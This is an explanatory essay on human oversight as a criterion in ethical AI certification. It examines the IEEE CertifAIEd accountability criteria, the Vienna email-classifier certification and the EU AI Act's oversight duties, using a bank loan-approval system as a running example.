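# Human oversight as a goal of ethical AI certification

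## What human oversight is for and what certification does

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to monitor an AI system, judge its outputs and intervene when something goes wrong. In ethical AI certification, an independent body checks whether a product, organisation or person meets written ethical criteria and, if so, states this in writing. People who write such criteria usually consider human oversight necessary for a trustworthy system.

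The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also publishes technical standards, runs a certification programme of this kind. Its specification for ethical accountability begins with the history of industrial automation, which made goods cheap and consistent, though most automated processes kept a person at some stage to oversee and control the critical steps. Learning systems, which find patterns in data and do not need explicit instructions for each task, make it possible to reduce that person's role in operation, control and supervision, and finally to remove it. The IEEE grants that this saves money, may reduce errors and lets an organisation handle far more transactions, but it worries that nobody may then be able to tell whether the automated decisions are fair, explicable or even rational.

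The machinery in older plants often required a human operator. When machinery no longer requires one, someone has to decide to put a person there and know what purpose that person will serve.

### Definitions and arrangements

A usable definition comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. In the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing on automated decisions, oversight means the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. All three parts matter. A person who watches but cannot intervene is a spectator, and a person who can intervene but never evaluates the outputs has no reason to. People can do this work before launch, during operation or in later audits. The EDPS concentrates on operation, because that is the last moment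 at which someone can stop an output before it affects anybody. (It also separates "meaningful" from "effective" oversight, a distinction that matters once one asks whether oversight works.)

Lawyers often use a narrower idea. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define a human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular decision that an algorithm helps to make. They chose this definition because regulators tend to think that way, but they call it misleading because people also select the training data, frame the question the system answers and carry out its conclusions. In their example, an elevator has had no human in the loop since the operators left if its task is only to move the car up and down, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. Whether a system has a human in the loop therefore depends largely on which steps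 are counted as part of the task. A bank could truthfully claim that its lending has a human in the loop because a clerk types in the application, but the claim would tell an applicant almost nothing.

The ethics guidelines from the European Commission's expert group on AI name three ways to arrange oversight: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. A loan-approval system, one of the cases in *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), shows how they differ. The system takes in an applicant's income, credit history and reason for borrowing, estimates how likely the applicant is to default, and recommends whether to lend.

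With a human in the loop, a loan officer makes every decision. The officer reads the file and the system's recommendation and may override it, perhaps because the applicant has just changed jobs or is in a temporary difficulty that the score treats as permanent. With a human on the loop, the system sends out decisions itself while a supervisor watches the results, looks into anomalies and can step in. A human in command, who might be a senior risk manager, decides whether the bank should score loans in this way at all, for which loans and under what conditions, and can suspend the system if it turns out to disadvantage one group.

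The arrangements require very different numbers of staff. Suppose the bank receives 2,000 applications a day and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all takes about 333 hours a day, which requires about 42 officers working eight-hour shifts. If the system decides alone and flags 2 per cent of cases, one supervisor can review those 40. But that supervisor sees mainly flagged cases, and the system does not flag mistakes it makes with high confidence. The EDPS warns that such systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own capabilities.

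These labels are not used consistently. Crootof and colleagues count as "in the loop" many people whom others would place "on" it. Kandikatla and Radeljić choose the arrangement by risk, which they judge by how strongly the system's output drives the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. They rate loan approval high on both counts and so assign it a human in command. But their loan officer mostly decides individual cases, and in another passage they place credit approval under human in the loop. It seems better to reserve "in the loop" for a person who decides individual cases and "in command" for one who makes decisions about the system, though a bank may well want both.

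### What the person is there to do

It is harder to say why a human should be involved. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who insist on a human rarely state what they want the human to accomplish, so nobody can tell whether adding one has helped. They offer a non-exhaustive list of nine roles and note that one person often fills several. The table applies their list to the bank.

| Role | What the person does at the bank | What the person needs |
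|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Reverses wrong decisions, adjusts for unusual circumstances, counteracts bias | Information, time and the power to change the result |
| Resilience | Takes over, or stops lending, when the system fails | A way to shut the system off and the skill to assess loans without it |
| Justificatory | Gives the applicant reasons | Insight into how the system reached its output |
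| Dignitary | Treats the applicant as a person and not as a data record | Contact with the applicant and, on some accounts, the ability to act on what the applicant says |
| Accountability | Answers for the decision | Real authority, if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that the bank has done something about automation | Presence |
| Friction | Slows the process down | A step that the system cannot skip |
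| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that automation would otherwise remove | A post |
| Interface | Enters data for the applicant and passes on the result | Familiarity with the system and its jargon |

Most people who ask for oversight have correction in mind, which at its simplest means catching plain mistakes. Crootof and colleagues give the example of MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to look for benefit fraud. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and, when no answer came, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 per cent of the fraud findings were still wrong. The two figures alone do not establish that the reviewers caused this large difference, since the cases may have differed.

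Correction can also mean fitting a sound general rule to a particular case. A program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment may assume that the hospital can give a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one can adjust the estimate. The loan officer who spots a temporary hardship makes the same kind of correction, and needs the applicant's file and the authority to depart from the score.

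People who review decisions one at a time can miss bias. A loan officer may find every refusal reasonable and still not notice that the bank refuses one group far more often than another with similar finances, because the pattern shows only in the totals. To find and correct it, the bank needs an analyst with data on thousands of decisions and enough authority to have the model changed. A better override button for the officer would not replace that analyst.

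Giving reasons takes less power and a different kind of knowledge. Crootof and colleagues observe that a person whose role is genuinely to justify a decision must have insight into how the machine made it but need not be able to change it. A well-briefed adviser at the branch could do this, but the bank may settle for only appearing to give reasons. Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, in a study that Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people thought a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. Having a person deliver a refusal might therefore make it easier to accept, even when the reasons given have little to do with how the system produced it.

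Holding someone accountable for decisions they have no real power over can harm that person. Crootof and colleagues think it is legitimate to hold a human responsible who has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. An officer who must sign hundreds of refusals a day and cannot see what the scores are based on has none of these. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that such arrangements involve many technical design choices and can fail for reasons outside the person's control, and warns lawmakers against "scapegoating" the nearest person.

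The roles can also conflict. A regulator could require human approval of individual trades to curb high-frequency trading, but reviewers whom a bank hires to slow decisions down no longer serve that purpose if they become quick. People often defend jobs by appealing to error correction. Crootof and colleagues remark that professionals can easily argue that they must stay to catch errors, when a better algorithm might reduce errors more but eliminate their jobs. Someone who values dignity may also accept a less accurate process to protect it. Lawmakers can combine these aims in a single rule. Crootof and colleagues read the oversight duty in the EU's draft AI Act as meant partly to correct errors and partly to protect dignity.

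So the bank may need a loan officer, an analyst, an adviser, an executive who can withdraw the software, and someone who can run lending without it. The phrase "subject to human oversight" could refer to any of these people.

### How certification works

Certification is meant to solve problems like that of a rejected loan applicant who cannot see whether anybody read her file. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, define it as the attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria, and they see its main use as narrowing the gap between what insiders know and what outsiders can find out. Some qualities, such as bias, become apparent only over many observations, which few individuals can make. Others, which they call "Potemkin attributes", can never be observed from outside, such as how thoroughly a developer tested a system.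 Whether a loan officer weighs the system's recommendation or merely clicks "confirm" seems to be one of these.

In rough outline, somebody first writes the criteria for certification, for instance that an officer with authority to reverse refusals reviews each one. The bank then supplies evidence, which could include its written procedures, training records and a log of how often officers override the system. An assessor compares the evidence with the criteria. This can mean anything from reading application materials to auditing the system and the way people use it, and the value of the result depends heavily on which of these the assessor does. In the IEEE's scheme, for example, assessors score the evidence from 1 to 5, and 3 is normally enough to pass. If the bank passes, the certifier, which may be the same body as the assessor, issues the certificate.

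Certificates expire, and even before they do, the system and the law change and experienced officers leave. The IEEE cautions that a certification becomes progressively less effective during its period of validity unless someone updates it.

Assessors are themselves checked through accreditation. A separate body, often a national one, examines whether the assessor is competent and impartial enough to assess against a given set of criteria. The accreditation body does not then review every certificate that the assessor supports.

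A certificate can cover a product, a management system or a person, and each kind establishes something different. A product certificate for the loan system could establish that the screen shows the main grounds for a score and that an officer can override it. A certificate for the bank's management system would cover who reviews refusals, how the bank trains them, and what it does when they report a fault. ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, works at this level in other industries. A personal certificate would attest that a particular officer has the knowledge to do the review. None of these certificates implies the others. The bank could buy a well-designed system but give officers no time to use it, or employ a well-qualified officer to work with a system that has no override.

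Strictly speaking, only an independent body's statement is a certification. Conformity assessment is the wider term for any procedure that checks whether requirements are met, including a company's assessment of itself. Cihon and colleagues use "certification" more loosely and speak of "self-certification" when the party that wants the certificate also issues it. They acknowledge the conflict of interest and think that audits and liability can sometimes limit it. With self-assessment, the bank already knows its own system best and can start immediately, but the result gives a sceptic no reason to believe it. Third-party assessment is more likely to give one, provided that the assessor gathers its own evidence and does not rely only on the bank's documents.

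Even an honest certification process can fail in two ways, which Cihon and colleagues draw from management research. First, the certificate may be inaccurate, for example if it says officers review every refusal when they actually approve refusals without checking them. Second, the certificate may be accurate but its criteria may not achieve their purpose. Officers may review every refusal individually, for example, but the bias remains because nobody looks at the totals. Closer inspection would help only with the first problem.

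Some evidence from other fields suggests that certification can change what organisations do. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, which found that certified companies were more likely to have the relevant practices in place, and that companies with those practices improved their environmental performance. These are correlations, and better-run companies may be keener to apply. Emissions are also much easier to measure than how attentively a loan officer oversees an AI system.

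People who accept all of this still disagree about what a certificate for human oversight should require. The IEEE's criteria reflect one view, that a responsible person should stay in control of the system and be answerable for what it does. A second view treats oversight as a safety control that the provider builds into the product and somebody checks before it goes on sale. A third is that a bank making a serious decision about an applicant owes her human involvement, whatever the error rate. A fourth is that oversight counts only if there is evidence that it works. Critics of all four views think that oversight rules put responsibility on the person at the screen when it belongs with those who chose to build the system and use it.

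## The view that certification should keep a responsible person in control

Before a certifier approves a system, supporters of ethics certification want evidence that someone can understand it, stop it and answer for what it does. For example, a bank that lets software refuse a loan is still responsible for the refusal. If nobody at the bank understands the software well enough to question it, or has the authority to stop it, none of its staff can give the applicant the answer the bank owes them.

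### Why responsibility should stay with people

The IEEE explains its reasoning in its accountability specification, which defines ethical accountability as taking responsibility for actions, omissions and outcomes, and for their ethical consequences. It worries that as AI systems enter more of daily life, people will defer to them, question them less often and find it easier to avoid responsibility. These systems can also draw on far more data than any person or organisation could examine. The IEEE thinks they could distort what people take in and how they act, in ways people cannot defend themselves against, even though those people may be liable for the results.

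The IEEE considers it premature to hold an AI system itself responsible, and wants responsibility to remain with the people and organisations that create these systems. That responsibility extends beyond the loan officer to the firm that built the scoring model and the executives who chose to use it. The IEEE's current summary of the programme describes accountability as "Human oversight and responsibility for AI outcomes", as if oversight and responsibility were a single subject.

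Certification can add to the legal liability banks already face. According to the IEEE, accountability extends beyond liability for breaking a rule, and legal systems differ in how they treat it. Certification can also catch problems earlier than a lawsuit can. An applicant can sue only if she knows that something went wrong, and by then she has lost the loan. A certifier can ask who would stop the system, and find out if nobody would, before applicants are harmed.

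Sceptics may object that giving someone a title does not make her attentive. Supporters can accept this and still defend the certificate, because even an attentive officer achieves nothing if she has no permission to reverse a refusal or cannot see what drove the score. An assessor can find both defects from the bank's rules and a demonstration of the software. Naming a person in advance may also change their behaviour, since an executive who has to sign for a system has a reason to ask what it does. This is plausible, but the IEEE offers no measurements to support it.

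### From ECPAIS to CertifAIEd

The IEEE's programme began in 2018 as the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS) and is now called CertifAIEd. Its working groups first wrote criteria for transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias, and later added privacy. Volunteers with backgrounds in law, computing, safety, auditing and other fields made up the accountability group, and they held 16 workshops to collect ideas.

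The first real test came in 2021 at Wiener Stadtwerke, a company owned by the City of Vienna that provides transport, energy, telecommunications and burial services. Its stated reason for taking part was close to the IEEE's own, that systems that decide autonomously must not work unsupervised, especially when they deal directly with people and their data. Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the company, describes the case in the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics Applied to the City of Vienna*. The customer service department of the group's energy company received more than 1,000 emails a day. Staff had to skim each one and assign it to one of about 15 categories so that the right team could answer it. Even at less than 30 seconds an email, this took one person's whole working day. The company trained a classifier to do the sorting, using several hundred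 thousand emails that staff had already sorted. Staff still read every email, decide what to do about it and write the reply.

Five IEEE experts first heard how the system worked and how it would affect staff. They then rated how likely it was to undermine each of 26 ethical values, including dignity, trust and the avoidance of discrimination, in concrete situations. They judged the overall risk low and chose accountability as the most relevant of the four sets of criteria. The company had to answer 43 accountability criteria, including "human authority and autonomy", and did so in a 150-page document that the IEEE calls a Case for Ethics. Neppel, Schabus and colleagues (2022) describe the division of labour in *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, a set of German slides on AI in public administration. The company described the system and gathered the evidence, a step the slides describe as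 "Einiges an Arbeit" ("quite a bit of work"), while the IEEE rated the risk, selected the criteria and judged the result.

In the press release *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021), the IEEE Standards Association presented Vienna as the first city in the world to earn the mark. Experts had assessed software for sorting emails.

The Vienna case is also an easy one for human oversight. If the classifier sends a question about a gas bill to the wrong team, the person who opens the email will probably notice and can forward it in a few minutes. If a bank wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant may simply go away, leaving the officer with no sign of the mistake. Schabus concluded that the framework provides enough scrutiny to protect the people affected, but he worked for the company that received the certificate. His account is good evidence of how the process runs,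 but weaker evidence that the process would expose poor oversight of a riskier system.

The number of authorised assessors has grown quickly. The IEEE Standards Association counted 167 in 28 countries in November 2024. By July 2026, the list in the association's *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd* had about 305 names, nearly half of them lead assessors. Authorisation lasts two years, and the association says that completing the training is not enough to obtain it.

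The number of certified products is harder to establish. The most recent named one is d-AI-logue, an educational platform from the Greek research centre NCSR Demokritos, which asks pupils guided questions and avoids giving direct answers. The IEEE Standards Association's *Responsible AI for Children* announced in October 2026 that d-AI-logue was the first product to pass under an extension of CertifAIEd for children's products. Under this extension, assessors evaluate the finished product, and the developer must keep demonstrating compliance as the product changes. Georgios Petasis, who coordinates d-AI-logue, said that the certificate demonstrates a commitment to human oversight, among other things, but he did not say who would oversee pupils' conversations with the platform.

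The IEEE Standards Association also certifies individuals, through its *IEEE CertifAIEd Professional Certification*. Applicants need a year's experience of using AI at work, and must take a course on the IEEE's ethical framework and how to apply it, then pass an exam. The certificate lasts three years, and about 240 people were on the register in late 2026. A loan officer who passed would know what accountability requires, but might still be unable to recognise a bad credit decision.

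### The accountability criteria

The IEEE built its accountability criteria around eight goals. Five are "drivers", which make an organisation more accountable, and three are "inhibitors", which make it less so. The working group included inhibitors because staffing, management and technical limits often frustrate good intentions.

Under the governance driver, the bank would have to supply an organisation chart that includes its suppliers, with named posts for areas such as risk management and data protection. Under clarity of operations, it would specify what the loan system is for and how it should behave in each setting, and support this with design documents and manuals. Human oversight and upholding an "ethical profile" are separate drivers. For the ethical profile, the bank would keep a register of ethical issues and supply audit reports and interviews with employees, business partners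 and, where relevant, clients. It would also need a page on its website showing that a human operator can challenge the system's decisions.

The remaining driver, user interactions, concerns the applicant. She must be able to learn beforehand that an AI system is involved, opt out of using it, challenge its decision effectively, understand the terms and later review what happened. The IEEE's example of an opt-out is speaking to a human operator. The applicant can also supply facts that internal review would miss because they are not in her file. An officer may see six weeks without income and accept the refusal, while the applicant can explain that she was between two permanent jobs.

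The first inhibitor on the list is error. The IEEE assumes that AI systems will always make some random errors and that people will add systematic ones, so it wants the organisation to record incidents and measure how quickly it can respond to an emergency, for example with a "red button" procedure. Another inhibitor is missing or inadequate records. The evidence here includes logs of who did what with the system, how and when.

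Rubber-stamping is the inhibitor that sounds most relevant to oversight, but the IEEE uses the term for an organisation that meets ethical requirements in letter and not in spirit, with as little effort as possible. The remedies are an ethics policy that the organisation can implement and measure, and regular discussion of ethics by the board. The evidence includes board minutes, annual reports, questionnaires from business partners and attention to ethics when hiring. None of this would necessarily reveal a loan officer who approves 200 refusals in a morning without opening a file.

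The IEEE divides the duties among five kinds of duty holder. A developer designs the system, an integrator assembles and tests it for a particular customer, an operator uses it to deliver a service, a maintainer keeps it running, and a regulator enforces the rules. One organisation can hold several of these roles. End users count as stakeholders but have no duties. In the loan example, a software firm might be both developer and maintainer, and the bank the operator. This fits the view that responsibility extends along the whole chain. However, the IEEE assigns the human oversight requirement to all five without saying which part belongs to whom. If the screen does not show the grounds for a score, the bank can blame the developer for leaving them out, and the developer can blame the bank for not asking for them. The certificate helps only if the parties settle this in writing, which is presumably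 why the IEEE asks for organisation charts so often.

Low-impact systems have to meet the fewest criteria, medium-impact systems have to meet more, and high-impact systems have to meet all of them. A system is high-impact if it is likely to harm anyone's well-being, health, safety, security, privacy or welfare. Lending would almost certainly count as high-impact, since someone wrongly refused a loan can lose a home or a business.

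The IEEE marks all eight goals as mandatory and lists them all at the high-impact level. Read literally, this means a low-impact system need not meet the human oversight goal. Yet the Vienna classifier, which was rated low risk, had to answer a criterion on human authority. Probably each goal breaks down into more detailed "Level 2" criteria, and assessors select from these according to risk. The public specification leaves out the Level 2 criteria, so an outsider cannot easily check this. One reader who was considering the framework commented beneath Schabus's article to ask what the 26 values and 43 criteria were.

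Assessors judge the evidence in two ways. They first establish whether there are any critical findings, meaning serious failures to meet a mandatory requirement. They then give an overall score:

- 5: excels baseline requirements
- 4: sustains baseline requirements
- 3: meets baseline requirements
- 2: needs improvement
- 1: does not meet requirements

Certification may require more than the usual pass mark of 3 where the risk is particularly high. The overall score is based on the results for the parts of a goal, but the IEEE does not publish a formula for combining them. If an assessor simply averaged six parts, a bank that scored 4 on five of them and 1 on its ability to stop the system would average 3.5 and pass. The check for critical findings should prevent this, but only if the assessor treats the bank's inability to stop the system as critical.

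The IEEE states in capital letters that the specification is not an IEEE standard. It did not go through the consensus process used for the organisation's formal standards, and the IEEE supplies it "as is" and "with all faults". Many documents carry similar disclaimers, and the wording does not mean the criteria are bad. But a customer who sees "IEEE" on a certificate may well assume that the certificate is based on a formal standard.

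### The human oversight requirement

The IEEE labels human oversight G3. The goal is for people to understand the system's behaviour well enough to intervene, and to have a process for refusing to let an activity continue while they assess the situation. The organisation must demonstrate a "human oversight capability" throughout the life cycle of the product, service or system. This includes any mechanism for intervening, and measures to guard against and mitigate harm that people might do by using it.

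Six items of evidence satisfy the requirement:

1. Explanation tools, which the developer implements from the design phase onwards so that people can understand and review the system.
2. Reasonable and proportionate human review.
3. A human intervention protocol.
4. A "black box" scenario protocol.
5. Management sign-off of the intended use and what it implies for risk.
6. An organisation chart with lines of responsibility and accountability throughout the life cycle.

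The IEEE comes closest to saying how much oversight is enough in the second item. For an AI chip in a fire alarm or a thermostat, it accepts a focused review during design and manufacture, with product liability to deal with later faults. For more sophisticated systems, such as healthcare robots, insurance, personnel decisions and algorithmic banking, it expects human review over the full life cycle. The loan system therefore needs such review, but this does not settle whether an officer must look at each application, since a yearly review of the whole model is also a human review during the life cycle.

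The IEEE does not define the "black box" protocol. It presumably covers what staff should do when nobody can explain an output. At the bank, a sensible rule might require an officer who cannot find the reason for a refusal to assess the application without the score.

The duty to guard against harmful intervention is unusual and, I would argue, one of the better parts of G3, because people often discuss oversight as if a human could only improve things. An officer might reverse refusals for applicants who remind her of herself, or reject good applicants whom the system had scored correctly. The bank could guard against this by requiring a written reason for each reversal and having an analyst compare reversals across groups of applicants. But none of the six items of evidence is specific to this duty. It belongs most naturally in the intervention protocol, but a bank could write a protocol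 that covers only when officers may step in. An assessor who checked all six items might therefore never ask about the harm that officers could do.

### The loan system goes through certification

The IEEE Standards Association's *AI Ethics Certification* describes a four-stage process. In the first stage, an enquiry, an assessor and the bank agree on what they are assessing. If the scope is the scoring software alone, the assessment may leave out the officers and their working conditions. A certificate for human oversight should cover the lending service, from the application to the reply.

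The next step is ethical profiling, in which the bank and the assessor agree on which human values the system affects and how strongly. From this they derive the risk level and the sets of criteria that apply. In Vienna the experts rated 26 values, and an assessor could do the same here by working through concrete cases, such as an applicant with an irregular income or one whose postcode correlates with ethnicity. Discrimination and dignity would score very differently than they did for email sorting. The bank would probably need the criteria for bias and transparency as well as those for accountability, since file-by-file review can miss bias. The bank has an interest in a milder profile, because a lower risk level means fewer criteria. In Vienna, according to Neppel and colleagues, the IEEE led the risk rating itself, which seems safer.

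In the assessment stage, the bank collects evidence for each criterion, and the assessor clarifies the requirements and gives feedback. The table applies the six items under G3 to the bank. The left-hand column comes from the IEEE. The other two columns, which the IEEE does not prescribe, illustrate what a demanding assessor could ask for.

| Evidence under G3 | What the bank could submit | What would show how officers use it |
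|---|---|---|
| Explanation tools | A demonstration on real files of the main grounds for each score | Officers explain past refusals in their own words |
| Proportionate human review | A plan of reviews from design to retirement, with staff rotas | Time that officers spent on each file |
| Intervention protocol | Rules on who may reverse a refusal or suspend the system | Past reversals and suspensions, with reasons |
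| "Black box" protocol | Rules for scores that nobody can explain | Files in which officers applied the rules |
| Management sign-off | The signed statement of use and risks | Minutes of what executives questioned or changed |
| Organisation chart | Named people for each stage, with deputies | Interviews in which those people describe their duties |

Simple arithmetic can show whether these documents are consistent. Suppose the system recommends refusing 600 of the bank's 2,000 daily applications, and the protocol requires an officer to spend ten minutes on each refusal. That is 100 hours of work a day, which would take 13 officers on eight-hour shifts. If the rota lists only four officers, they have 32 hours between them, or just over three minutes for each refusal. The bank therefore cannot be following both the protocol and the rota, even though each might look acceptable on its own.

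The bank then writes its Case for Ethics, explaining how it meets each criterion. In the final stage, a separate authorised certifier reviews this document and related material, writes a report suggesting improvements and, if satisfied, issues the certificate and adds the system to a public registry. The separate certifier is a useful safeguard because the assessor has already spent time helping the bank present its evidence. But the certifier mostly sees what the bank chose to submit, and the IEEE Standards Association's outline does not require anyone to observe an officer at work.

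The IEEE Standards Association's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* also describes a cheaper option, a "basic review" by a single licensed lead assessor. After the review, the bank can pay $499 a year to appear in a registry of assessed products. An upgrade to full certification costs $2,999, with the listing fee credited against it. The association states that the basic review does not meet the requirements for product certification. However, the licensed logo reads "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd", and few loan applicants will know that "assessed" means less than "certified".

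### Pass or fail

ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI systems and trains auditors to apply them, also believes that people must remain answerable. However, under its criteria, a system either passes or fails each criterion rather than receiving a score out of five.

Yes-or-no criteria are attractive for human oversight because a bank fails if it has no officer who can suspend the loan system, however good its organisation chart. Two auditors who look at the same evidence are also more likely to agree on a yes or no than on the choice between "meets" and "sustains". But yes-or-no questions work best for things that either exist or do not, such as an override button or a training course. Whether officers have enough time is a matter of degree, so someone has to set a threshold, such as ten minutes a file, before an auditor can pass or fail it. If the threshold is badly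 chosen, the result will be clear but won't show whether officers have enough time. The IEEE's scale leaves room for judgement about quality, but it also allows an assessor to be lenient.

ForHumanity's teaching also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An auditor who knows about it may ask whether a loan officer sees the system's recommendation before or after reading the file, and whether reversing a refusal takes more clicks and more explanation than accepting it. The IEEE raises the same concern when it warns of over-reliance and deference, but none of the six items under G3 mentions it. Trained auditors can find conditions that encourage the bias, but their training doesn't directly help the officer, who may have taken a course on it herself and still defer to the machine after reviewing hundreds of scores in a day.

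### Documents and what overseers do

Most of the evidence under G3 consists of documents. The two protocols, the management sign-off and the organisation chart describe what people should do or who should do it. An assessor can at least confirm that the explanation tools work by trying them. The evidence for human review could be a written plan or completed reviews, depending on what the assessor accepts.

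The Vienna submission was similar. Schabus's account for the IEEE Standards Association lists technical documentation, screenshots, meeting minutes, strategy papers, and process and role definitions, and the slides by Neppel and colleagues add the results of data analyses. A role definition establishes that an employee may step in but does not record whether she has ever done so.

The IEEE asks for better evidence under other goals in the same specification: logs of who did what with the system under the goal on records, measured response times under the goal on errors, and interviews under the goal on the ethical profile. An assessor who applied these to human oversight could learn that officers spend 40 seconds on a typical file, or that nobody has pressed the red button even in a drill. Since a high-impact system must satisfy all the goals, the bank should have this material anyway. The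 assessor seems to be free to decide whether to use it to judge G3.

Even good logs cannot show how many wrong refusals the officers missed. If officers reverse 12 of 600 refusals, the other 588 may have been correct, or the officers may have missed dozens of mistakes. Finding out requires a test using cases with known correct answers, which G3 does not include.

Supporters of this view could reply that they never promised accuracy. They wanted a person who is in control and can fairly be held responsible for the result, and people can be held responsible for decisions that turn out to be wrong. I think this reply is reasonable, but it does not justify a certificate based on documents alone. An officer who has three minutes for each file is hardly in control of the decision, even if the chart names her and the protocol gives her every power she needs. To show that she has the control they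 ask for, supporters would need the rota and the logs as well as the chart.

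## The view that oversight is a safety control to be built in and checked

Product-safety law requires manufacturers to make a dangerous product safe before selling it. The maker of a factory press designs out the dangers it can, adds guards and a stop control for the rest, and tells the buyer how to use the machine. An inspector can check all of this before the press reaches a factory. The EU's AI Act applies much the same approach to software. On this view, human oversight is like the stop control on the press. It is one safeguard among several, and it works only if the manufacturer has provided for it.

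*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German engineering association VDE, describes oversight as a "mandatory risk control", with design duties for providers and operational duties for deployers. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up edition of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the definitions of both terms. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. In the loan example, the software firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own scoring system is both.

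### The case for building oversight in

The best way to deal with an error is to prevent it before it reaches an overseer. Suppose that 5 per cent of the loan system's 2,000 daily recommendations are wrong and that officers catch half of them, leaving 50 wrong decisions a day. If the software firm trains the model on better data and cuts the error rate to 1 per cent, officers who still catch half will leave only 10. They may well catch a smaller share once mistakes become rare, but even if they caught none, 20 wrong decisions would be better than 50. This is why the Act combines oversight with requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so that the overseer has to deal only with the errors that remain.

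Oversight also requires some work that only the provider can do. A loan officer cannot add a screen that shows the reasons for a score, and the bank may have no access to the model that produced it. If the provider supplies 50 banks, one design change helps officers at all of them. A bank that learns after buying the software that its officers cannot reverse a refusal has far fewer ways to fix the problem.

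Supporters of this view also don't need to settle who is to blame. The IEEE's accountability criteria begin with the people who answer for the system, whereas a product inspector checks whether the override works. An applicant who is wrongly refused benefits from a working override even if nobody establishes who was at fault.

The comparison with the press is weakest where the harm is hard to see. A crushed hand is obvious, but a discriminatory refusal may look like any other refusal, so engineers get far less feedback about their designs. Under the Act, oversight should nonetheless protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, which is difficult to achieve with methods developed for machinery.

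### Article 14 paragraph by paragraph

The Act's main rule on oversight applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, hiring and biometric identification. The rule has five paragraphs in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition that includes the amendments of July 2026.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design these systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The requirement depends heavily on the word "effectively", but the article sets no figure for how many wrong outputs an overseer should catch.

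Under paragraph 2, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the other requirements. This covers both the system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. The definition may cover careless oversight too. If the instructions tell loan officers to read the file before confirming a refusal, and hurried officers confirm refusals without opening it, they are misusing the system in a predictable way. A software firm might therefore withhold the score until the officer has opened the file. The text supports this reading but does not state it explicitly.

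Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system where this is technically feasible, identify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the loan system, a built-in measure could be a hold on every refusal letter until an officer confirms it. A measure for the bank could be a rule that two officers must review any refusal of a business loan. Paragraph 3 matters in practice because it lets a provider hand part of the work to the deployer as instructions.

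Paragraph 4 sets out what the overseers themselves must be able to do. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that, "as appropriate and proportionate", they can:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision
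- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure

An inspector can test items (d) and (e) by trying them. Items (a) to (c) concern the overseer's thinking, which a provider can encourage but not guarantee. The software firm could display a warning when an applicant differs from everyone in the training data, and could list the main grounds for each score, but the officer might ignore both.

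Item (b) is the strangest of the five because it makes a provider responsible for keeping officers aware of a psychological tendency, automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how difficult this duty would be to enforce. An authority can check whether the manual mentions automation bias, but proving that an officer was unaware of it when she confirmed a refusal is much harder, and proving that the provider was responsible for her lack of awareness is harder still.

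The "safe state" in item (e) also differs between products. Halting the loan system is fairly harmless if applications then wait for an officer, but less so for someone whose house purchase depends on an answer that day. Stopping an insulin pump could endanger the patient. A provider therefore has to work out what should happen after someone presses the stop button, and who takes over.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which typically means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

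The requirement that the two reviewers check each match separately is important. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm about one false match in a hundred. But if the same close resemblance misleads both reviewers, or the second trusts the first, the figure could remain near one in ten.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national legislators have judged it disproportionate and set this out in law. Police and border authorities are obvious users of these systems, and a false match can lead to an arrest, so the exception could remove the second reviewer from some of the cases where the person affected most needs one.

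### The deployer's duties under Article 26

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems, such as the bank, to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow the provider's instructions for use. If the software firm tells the bank to have an officer review every refusal, the bank must therefore ensure that this happens.

Deployers must also assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". For the bank, this rules out giving the job to a trainee who cannot reverse a refusal. The article does not mention time or workload, but "support" should probably include enough time for each file, since an officer given three minutes for a ten-minute review lacks something she needs.

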